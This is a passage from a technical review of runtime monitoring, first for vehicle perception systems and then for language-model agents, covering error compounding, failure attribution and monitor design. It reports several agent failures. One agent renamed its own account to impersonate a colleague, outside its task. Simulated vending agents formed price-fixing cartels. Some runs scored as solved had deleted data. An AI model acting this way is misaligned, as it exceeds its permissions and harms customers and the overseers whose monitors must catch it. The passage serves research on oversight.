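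$$\Box\,\forall a@x\;\Box\,\forall b\,\big((a=b \wedge T(a)=T(b)) \Rightarrow C(a)=C(b)\big).$$

The notation $a@x$ stores the frame $x$ in which the program selected object $a$, so $C(a)$ is the label of $a$ in that frame. $C(b)$ is the label of $b$ in a later frame. The condition $a=b$ means that $a$ and $b$ have the same track identity. $T$ is the true class, and the condition on it allows the label to change when, for example, a cyclist gets off and walks.

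Both formulas can hold while the car is in danger. The first allows a miss in every third frame, which kept the tracker in the earlier example from starting a track. For that tracker, engineers would have to add a requirement such as three successive detections within the first second. The second formula holds if a label is steady but wrong, like the "bicycle" label in Tempe when the car had its last chance to stop.

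Engineers can also easily relax a requirement too far. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if the rule about labels is too strict, engineers could require the right class in only four frames out of five. At ten frames a second, this allows two wrong labels and four label changes every second. Each change would have made Uber's old software start its prediction over. In a similar example from the patent, an object labeled as a cyclist must keep that label for the next five frames. The data pass once the formula also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. This is reasonable if the tracker ignores labels, but not if a label change erases the object's history.

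### What the checks found in real recordings

In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues proposed TQTL for checking detectors. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, they tested the detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO on driving videos. The most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, the software labelled a cyclist seen from behind as a pedestrian. The school's account gives no error rates, so it shows that the method finds errors but not how often they occur.

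Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the full data for one example of six KITTI frames covering 0.2 seconds. The label of object 2 starts as cyclist and switches between cyclist and pedestrian four times, which violates the rule against label changes.

The box coordinates suggest that the two label changes have different causes. When the label first changes to "pedestrian", the box is still as wide as the cyclist's, so the detector probably relabelled the same object. The second time, the box is only half as wide and almost matches the box of a separate pedestrian in the previous frame, so the tracker probably mixed up the identities. The logic assumes that every object keeps a unique identity, so a tracking error can look like a labelling error.

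Their program also found errors in KITTI's labels. One rule was that if a confidently detected object disappears while it is away from the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. Using this rule, the program found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 recordings. Checking one recording of 390 images took less than two seconds. Such errors matter because engineers use the same kind of labels to decide whether a detector missed something.

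### Checking requirements while driving

In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) describe a program that checks such formulas as each frame arrives. They tried two rules in the CARLA simulator. The first requires that any confidently detected object away from the image edge was also present in the previous frame. The second requires that the object's box overlaps its previous box by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, each check took about 0.6 milliseconds or less, compared with the 100 milliseconds between frames.

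The second formula contains a slip as printed. It requires the previous frame to contain some object that satisfies "if this is the same object, the boxes overlap". Any different object satisfies that condition, so the check passes whenever the previous frame contains another object. Replacing "if" with "and" would fix it. Engineers still need to test a formula on sequences that should fail, even though it is unambiguous.

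Even with a correct formula, a monitor takes time to detect a violation, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the car keeps moving in the meantime. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h when the detector first misses her. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.57 seconds. A monitor for the three-frame rule raises the alarm at the fourth miss, 0.3 seconds after the first, which leaves 0.27 seconds for the software and the brakes to respond. If the rule allowed five misses, 0.07 seconds would remain, and if it allowed six, the alarm would come too late.

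A stricter rule would leave more time but cause more unnecessary braking. With the persistent misses from the tracking example, even the three-frame rule would raise an alarm about every 27 seconds while a pedestrian was near.

### Who supplies the right answer on the road?

This calculation assumes that the monitor has a label showing that a pedestrian is there. A person can add such labels to a recording, but on the road the monitor has none. Cheng and colleagues list four indirect ways to find errors: comparing sensors, applying knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing successive outputs, and examining activity inside the network.

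Comparing successive outputs can reveal an error when the detector finds a pedestrian and then loses her. The monitor can require that a nearby object not vanish for more than three frames unless it leaves the view or something hides it. But if the detector never finds her, its outputs are consistent, so comparing them won't reveal the error. A second sensor might reveal it if that sensor detects her.

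Antonante and colleagues combine many such comparisons in a graph that links each test to the parts of the perception system that could have caused it to fail. One of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. One version of the graph also includes tests across time. They tried the monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In some realistic scenarios, the warning came early enough to stop the car before an accident. The computation typically took less than five milliseconds.

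Newer monitors estimate directly from images whether a requirement holds. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration. This method measures a network's errors on labelled examples and adds a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them. One calibration covers a whole family of formulas, so engineers can change the requirement without retraining the network.

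On a pedestrian-crossing benchmark, a design that estimates only the current situation and builds up the history frame by frame gave tighter limits for requirements over short periods than one that estimates the results of the basic time-based conditions directly. Over long periods, the second design's limits were up to four times tighter.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor and Kapoor (2026) write formulas that compare a network's internal description of the current image with descriptions of desired or forbidden scenes, without referring to named objects. The results closely matched the true answers in robot manipulation tasks, which are much more controlled than street traffic.

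Calibration still requires data. With $n$ independent calibration examples, the lowest error rate the standard method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 examples, and frames from the same approach do not count as independent. The guarantee also applies only if conditions on the road resemble those in the calibration data.

### Where the dangerous sequences come from

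A monitor can check only the sequences that engineers have specified. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project summary by developers of these logics, notes that there is no systematic way to extract requirements from perception data. The summary does not specify how many frames a wrong label may last.

For some machines, the answer follows from simple physics. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not hit people. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects. A car that stopped for everything its laser detected could hardly drive, so its monitor needs information about what the objects are. That information comes from the same kind of learned perception the monitor is supposed to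 check.

Salay and colleagues start from a list of hazardous situations and use physics, simulation and methods such as FMEA to find the dangerous error sequences. They mention a US government list that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes as a possible source of situations. The remaining 0.6% could be used to estimate what the analysis leaves out. But human drivers caused those crashes, and an automated car may crash in other ways, for example after braking for a phantom obstacle.

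Even a careful analysis can overlook a dangerous sequence. The figure of 14 misses applies only if the tracker is already following the stationary car. If a parked lorry hid that car until it was 34.7 metres away, the tracker would have no track to continue, and at 40 km/h, 12 misses at the start would be enough for a crash. Salay and colleagues suggest simulating random approaches and checking that every crash fits the pattern. That check could reveal this gap if the simulated misses last long enough.

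The set of patterns also depends on the rest of the software. After retraining the detector, engineers only need to remeasure its miss rates on the same test frames, but a change to the tracker or planner can change the pattern itself. For example, if a new tracker dropped objects after five misses instead of nine, ten misses would be enough for a crash. The probability of the pattern in ordinary scenes would then rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 300 with the same detector.

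*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that if a car's planner stops for one pedestrian just as it would for a group, counting every missed member of the group gives a misleading picture of the car's safety. If engineers changed the planner to choose a different path for a group, those misses would matter again, and the requirement would need revising even if the detector had not changed.

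## How do language-model agents fail when each step looks acceptable?

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task, with a language model choosing each action. A run can fail even though every action seemed reasonable when the agent took it. Checking the steps one at a time can therefore miss the failure, just as checking a detector's frames one at a time can.

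### The agent's loop

The agent reads the task, reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. It then repeats the cycle with the result added to its context window, the text that the model takes into account when it chooses the next action. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write this choice as

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}),$$

where $g$ is the goal, $\tau_{\le t}$ the record of all reasoning, actions and results up to step $t$, and $\pi$ the model's probabilities for each possible action.

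A language-model agent works in a closed loop, as a self-driving car does, because each action changes what it reads next. The context window serves as memory, and it keeps the agent's old reasoning and mistakes word for word until other software deletes or summarises them, whereas a tracker's memory fades. The outside world is a second memory, because a file the agent has changed stays changed whatever the context window contains.

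Delay matters much less for language-model agents than for automated driving, because most of their tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, don't change while the model is running. Exceptions include the benchmark Gaia2, which *The Agent Board* (2026) describes as having its own event clock.

### Why 99% per step need not mean 37% per task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps $H$ that an agent can complete with success rate $s$:

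$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps if its accuracy $p$ is 99% per step, and 693 steps if $p$ is 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that errors are independent and that agents never correct them. Real agents correct many of their errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Small models do worse; *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps.

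Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. Duan and colleagues' desktop agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the gap.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds recovery to the simple model. In its example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, 64% survive. To match that without recovery, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.6%.

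Correlated errors also change the result. If the error rate is still 1% but an error is followed by another nine times out of ten, as with the persistent misses in the tracking example, about 90% of 100-step runs would contain no errors, compared with 37% when errors are independent. The remaining runs would contain long clusters of errors.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that unusual tool calls cluster in runs by 22 models that attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee counted a tool as "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call to any other tool, the probability that the next call was also non-canonical rose by 22.7 percentage points. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs kept closer to the canonical tools. Lee describes this link as causal, but a misread file could cause both the unusual calls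 and the failure.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors cluster partly because the model's earlier mistakes remain in its input. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. Each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

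The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. They scored only the latest addition, so an old error in the total did not count against the model. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when the history contained errors, probably because language models learn to continue a text plausibly and more errors are a plausible way to continue a history full of them.

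Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to those answers.

Reasoning helps less when the model has to read a failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check the solutions before solving the problem themselves. On 21 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 58.6% to 20.5% and that of GPT-5 from 91.1% to 84.8%. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. In further tests on open-weight models, most still did worse even when they were told that the solution was wrong.

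Models also tend to repeat mistakes already in their context. In multiple-choice tests of seven open-weight models, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than 75% of wrong answers were such repeats. With four options, a wrong answer chosen at random would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time.

The effect is harder to measure in agents that do realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that difficult tasks can cause more errors and lower the success rate, so some of these agents might have failed anyway.

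Errors can also spread beyond one run or one agent. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes agents that derive general rules from records of their past work. A wrong rule leads to wrong actions, and the agent may derive the same rule again from the record of those actions, even if the original rule is gone. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's answers.

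### How common is each pattern?

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed for systems of several cooperating agents. It lists 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the MAST data consist of 1,642 runs from seven systems.

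Wang and colleagues had a language model apply the MAST labels to 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer research questions. A run could have several labels.

| Failure mode | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 49 | 52% |
| Verification missing or incomplete | 44 | 46% |
| Action doesn't match the reasoning | 43 | 45% |
| Repeats steps | 33 | 35% |
| Stops too early | 22 | 23% |
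| Drifts away from the task | 15 | 16% |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 5 | 5% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists repeated steps as the most common MAST failure, at 15.7%. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded Yet* (2024) describes an older test in which language models steered several agents across a map. In that test, 77% of failures occurred because the agents moved back and forth in one area, much as a vehicle can alternate between two plans.

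Some agents fail to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts the rate at 12.4%, whereas Wang and colleagues found this failure in few runs and premature stopping in over four times as many. In Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, 82% of failed runs continued well past the point after which the agent never recovered. The agents couldn't have known that they had reached that point, but some had another warning, because in 15% of failed runs the agent spent most of the remaining steps repeating essentially the same approach.

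All the agents tested by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) drifted further from their assigned goal when long tasks required them to adapt and the environment pushed them towards a different goal. Some apparent drift starts with faulty instructions. In 9 of the 15 runs that Wang and colleagues labelled as drifting, the fault began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task.

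An agent can fail because of a false belief it forms early. In 30.7% of the failed coding runs, the decisive error was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into its folder. The command printed nothing and didn't change the folder. The agent treated the lack of output as success and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository.

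In failed coding runs, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27. But in Lee's study, successful and failed runs did not differ measurably until after the halfway point. Both results could be right, because Lee recorded only which tools an agent used. An agent with a false belief can still use the usual tools, and its choice of tools may become unusual only when things start to go wrong.

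Agents often have the evidence they need to correct a false belief. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the false belief before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs.

These rates come from models released by 2025, and newer models probably fail less often. Also, no human checked the labels on the 95 runs.

### Steps that do harm only together

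In an invented example, a company asks an agent to copy its only backup to a new server, delete the original and update the new server's software. A check on each step approves an action if the task allows it, it makes sense at that point and it produces no error.

| Step | Action | Result | Step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for the backup on the old server | Found | Pass |
| 2 | Copy it to a folder with enough space on the new server | Copy complete | Pass |
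| 3 | Compare the two copies | Identical | Pass |
| 4 | Delete the backup from the old server | Deleted | Pass |
| 5 | Update the new server and restart it | Running normally | Pass |

The folder in step 2 was temporary storage, which the server empties whenever it restarts, so the backup is gone. The backup would have survived if the agent had skipped step 4 or step 5, or restarted the server before making the copy. A rule about the whole run, such as "at least one copy is always in permanent storage", would have stopped the agent at step 4. But someone would have had to write that rule in advance, and the check would need information about which folders are temporary.

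Wang and colleagues describe an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a question addressed to Alex to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A strict step check could have caught the renaming, which was outside the task. Each report that the agent was still waiting was accurate, but Alex could not reply because the question had gone to the wrong person.

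In a simpler case, an agent correctly sends a payment and, when no confirmation arrives, sensibly tries again. If only the confirmation was lost, the customer pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, giving each request a unique key, so the receiving system could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

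Researchers do not know how often individually acceptable steps combine to cause harm in ordinary use. Most test tasks run in isolated environments, and no action touched a shared system in 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs. Success scores can also hide harm. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and found that some runs scored as solved had deleted data or corrupted systems.

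### A year of running a vending machine

Some tests use very long runs of easy steps. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Every model tested failed in some runs, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so that was probably not the main cause. The second version lasts a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

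Recent models can keep a simulated vending business going, and attention has shifted to how they do it. In a test reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year, could email one another, and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, while Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in other business simulations. Checking each price separately would reveal nothing wrong, and checking each email might catch the proposal to fix prices but would miss agents that matched one another's prices without discussing them.

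### What the usual fixes cost

A step limit is the simplest fix. Successful recoveries in the coding runs took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took 12, so Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. But one recovery in Duan and colleagues' desktop runs took 78 steps, and a strict limit would have prevented it. A limit can also stop an agent halfway through a change, for instance after it deletes an old file but before it writes the new one.

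Repetition is a poor sign of failure, even though loop detection is easy to build. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones with Gemini 3 Flash. A detector that ended every repetitive run would therefore stop many that would have succeeded.

Detecting a real loop may not end it either. One system in Wang and colleagues' study has a coordinating agent that looks for loops. The agent often noticed them, but it then usually made a new plan based on the same false belief, and the loop returned in a different form.

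Starting a fresh context removes earlier mistakes from the model's input. In the running-total task, models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Those turns are enough for that task because the model needs only the last total, but an agent that forgets the customer's instructions or its own earlier payments can do new damage. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results and used up the context window faster.

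Cleaning an agent's record can do harm when the mistake remains outside it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue. They edited the record but left the wrong value in the plan, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured what share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

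| Edit to the record | Score without the correction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 51% (neutral note) | 66% |
| Rewrite the past action as if the agent had entered the right value | 50% (original record) | 44% |

Both edits gave the model the right answer, but the second made the entry look finished. The edits also differed in position and apparent author, so truth may not fully explain their different effects.

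In a second experiment, the researchers paused agents after a change to a database, then varied whether the change was present and whether the message about it reported success or failure. When the change was missing, agents completed the task 28% of the time after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, the rates were 49% and 38%. Software that shortens an agent's history should therefore keep a record of any mistake whose effects remain.

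Restarting the whole run is more drastic. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the canonical tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. The agent would have to repeat most of the work, and restarting can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

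A second model can watch the run and look for evidence that the agent has ignored. Wang and colleagues judged that such a reviewer could have caught the problem in 74% of their failed runs, but they did not rerun the agents to test this. Zhao and colleagues tested a monitor on unfinished coding runs. Its alarms were right 82% of the time. But even when given the task's requirements, it recognised only 28.8% of the runs that had passed the point of no recovery, and it rarely gave a warning before that point.

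## Can the step that caused an agent's failure be found?

In the run where GPT-5 wrote a website into the wrong folder, a reader of the log can trace the failure to step 2, where the agent assumed a command had succeeded because it printed no output. In the server example, it is harder to say which step lost the backup, because a different choice at any of three steps would have saved it.

Evaluators assess agent trajectories in three ways. In step-level judging, they decide whether each action is acceptable given what came before it. In trajectory-level judging, they give one verdict on the whole run, such as safe or unsafe. In failure attribution, they start from a failed run and identify the step responsible, and often the agent too if there were several.

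### Which step is decisive?

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use a common definition, under which the decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : a_t \text{ is wrong and correcting it leads to success}\,\}.$$

In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings share. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another compared the rankings at step 16 but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have made the run succeed, and step 16 was the earlier of the two.

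Without the word "wrong", the first step of almost any run would qualify, because a different first step might have led to success. But including the word means that somebody has to judge which steps were wrong.

A different definition can pick a different step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the fact-checking agent. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. The first definition picks step 5, but the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* picks step 40, because the agent could have read the policy at any time before it paid. A developer needs to know about step 5 to improve the agent's habits and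 about step 40 to block bad payments.

### Runs with no single decisive step

Suppose an agent handles refunds, and its run fails if it overpays customers by more than €10 in total. In the table, we assume that correcting one refund leaves the others unchanged.

| What the agent does | Corrections that would each rescue the run | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Overpays two customers by €20 each | None | None |
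| Overpays 11 customers by €1 each | Any of the 11 | The first, only because it came first |
| Overpays 12 customers by €1 each | None | None |

In the top row, either error is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one does not prevent it. In the bottom row, the harm accumulates across refunds, and no single refund contributes much.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the blame by averaging the effect of correcting each step over every order in which the corrections could happen. In the case with two large errors, each would get half the blame, and in the case with twelve small ones, each would get a twelfth. But twelve errors have 4,096 combinations of corrections, and an agent that behaves randomly needs several reruns for each. Causal Agent Replay assigns blame this way, though *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026)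 notes that the method's validation used only two synthetic models.

Runs often contain several errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of 143 runs in the TRAIL dataset contain more than one marked error, with an average of four per run.

They also searched for points of no return in 596 failed runs by a small customer-service agent. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the right actions could still complete the task. Only 66 runs, or 11%, had a change that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. The share of failed runs with such a change ranges from 2% for this agent's retail tasks to 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks.

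A failed run may have a step worth correcting even if it has no point of no return. In Canale and Soulis' study, when the models chose to replace the final step of a failed run, the agent then succeeded 90% of the time. Most of these runs were missing one action at the end.

### Do people agree on the step?

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. Experts marked one decisive step in each of its 184 failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif give the original accuracies as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

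Its successors show how much the labels depend on who assigns them. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' set of 220 runs, the experts' first labels had an agreement of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 536 runs, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them. The chosen step usually came very early in the run, which may have made agreement easier.

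For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark as many contributing steps as they liked in 289 runs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. The benchmark therefore keeps every expert's answer and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also labels a set of contributing steps instead of one.

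People agree much better on the kind of failure than on the step that caused it. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators classified failures in software tasks, for example as a fault of the agent or a defect in the task, and their agreement was 0.93. The best automated judge, which could run code, reached 0.83.

### Benchmarks with planted errors

*Who&When Pro* needs no human labels. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step and lets the run continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark keeps only the cases in which the error made the run fail. It contains 12,326 such cases.

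Planted errors can be easy to recognise by their wording rather than by their effect on the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step's reasoning without seeing any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found the error in 59% of the first system's runs.

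That system also stopped recording the agent's reasoning after the planted error. Models fine-tuned on these labels learned to use this gap and scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao filled the gap with plausible reasoning, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Scores for models without this training fell by at most 9 points.

On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will find an agent's own mistakes, especially if the method was trained on planted errors.

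### Reading the log

A model can read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it finds an error, or use binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error. The table shows how often each method found the exact step. The first two columns show Deng and colleagues' results for the model GLM-5.2. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model also received the correct answer to the task.

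| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 69.7% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 64.3% | 12.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% | – |
| Searching the log with tools | – | – | 30.3% |
| Searching, then re-running | – | – | 33.3% |

Reading the whole log at once is the worst of the three simple methods on Who&When and the best on TraceElephant. How the failure-causing step is defined may explain part of this difference, because a model that reads step by step is likely to stop at the first mistake, while TraceElephant's labels mark the missed chance to recover.

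DeFA first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It picked the exact labelled step more often than the other methods on both benchmarks where Deng and colleagues tested it. Its advantage almost disappears when near misses count. On Who&When, it came within three steps of the label in 72% of runs, compared with 69% for reading the whole log at once. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from the extra precision.

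The log's contents matter as much as the method. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy with the search tools fell from 30% to 17%.

### Re-running from an altered step

An evaluator can test a diagnosis directly by re-running the agent from just before the suspected step with a different action there. On TraceElephant, this added 3 percentage points, or about seven of 220 runs.

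A successful rerun does not prove that the diagnosis was right, because agents behave differently each time. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In one case, an agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never obtained the weather records, but on a rerun it guessed 30% from general patterns and the evaluator accepted the answer.

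Canale and Soulis deal with luck by adding a placebo. They replay the agent's original action at the same step, let the agent continue from there, and subtract the resulting success rate:

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success with the new action} - \text{success with the original action}.$$

The study ran five continuations of each kind. Thirteen models each diagnosed 62 failed runs of simulated office work, and the best, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51 percentage points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

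A benchmark that accepts only one step as the cause of a failure can reject a useful repair. In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Most models rewrote the email, which typically raised the number of successes from one to five out of five continuations. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number from none to three out of five. With so few continuations, the second improvement could be luck.

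Re-running also requires an environment that the evaluator can restore. Luan and colleagues could replay recorded messages exactly, but in one case Wikipedia's server refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

### Judging steps or whole runs

Checking each step separately can stop a bad payment before it is sent. It may miss harm that builds up over several acceptable steps, as in the backup example. It can also miss an agent that stops too early, unless the checker treats stopping as an action that needs approval. Evaluating the whole run can catch all of these failures, but too late to prevent the harm.

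A model that does well on whole trajectories may not do well on single steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that the safety model AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B beat the general model it was built on at the trajectory level but did worse at the step level.

False alarms add up when a checker judges many steps. One protocol in *AgentDoG* (2026) splits a run into turns and labels the run unsafe if any turn looks unsafe. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, each independently, it will flag 48% of safe 66-step runs.

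Whole-run monitors have trouble with false alarms too, because most runs succeed. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if a monitor flags 10% of good runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alarms are correct. It can also be hard to tell from a fluent log whether the run succeeded. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge customer-service runs from the text alone, it called 99% of them failures, and its confidence separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. Success in those tasks depended on the final state of the database.

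Canale and Soulis compared the two kinds of judging on the same failures. In one test, a model read the finished run, knowing it had failed. In the other, the model watched the run without knowing the outcome and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent took it. The table gives the causal repair in percentage points.

| Model | After the run | During the run | False alarms in 25 good runs |
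|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse during the run. It tended to step in early, on average 31% of the way through, and usually made the agent read a document or an order. The agent could still make its mistake later, so stepping in early did not necessarily help.

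The false alarms did almost no harm here, because the agents usually completed their tasks anyway. They could matter more in work where an interruption is harmful.

Live supervision took more computation than diagnosis afterwards. Judging by the number and length of their calls, the four models wrote 1.2 to 4.6 times as much text per run. Reading the log adds to the computation. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to the log, a checker that rereads everything at every step processes about 5 million tokens, 50 times as many as one reading at the end. *AgentTrust* (2026) reduces this computation by storing earlier results and examining only what has changed. Canale and Soulis instead checked only irreversible actions, about 17 per run.

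### Learning from single steps

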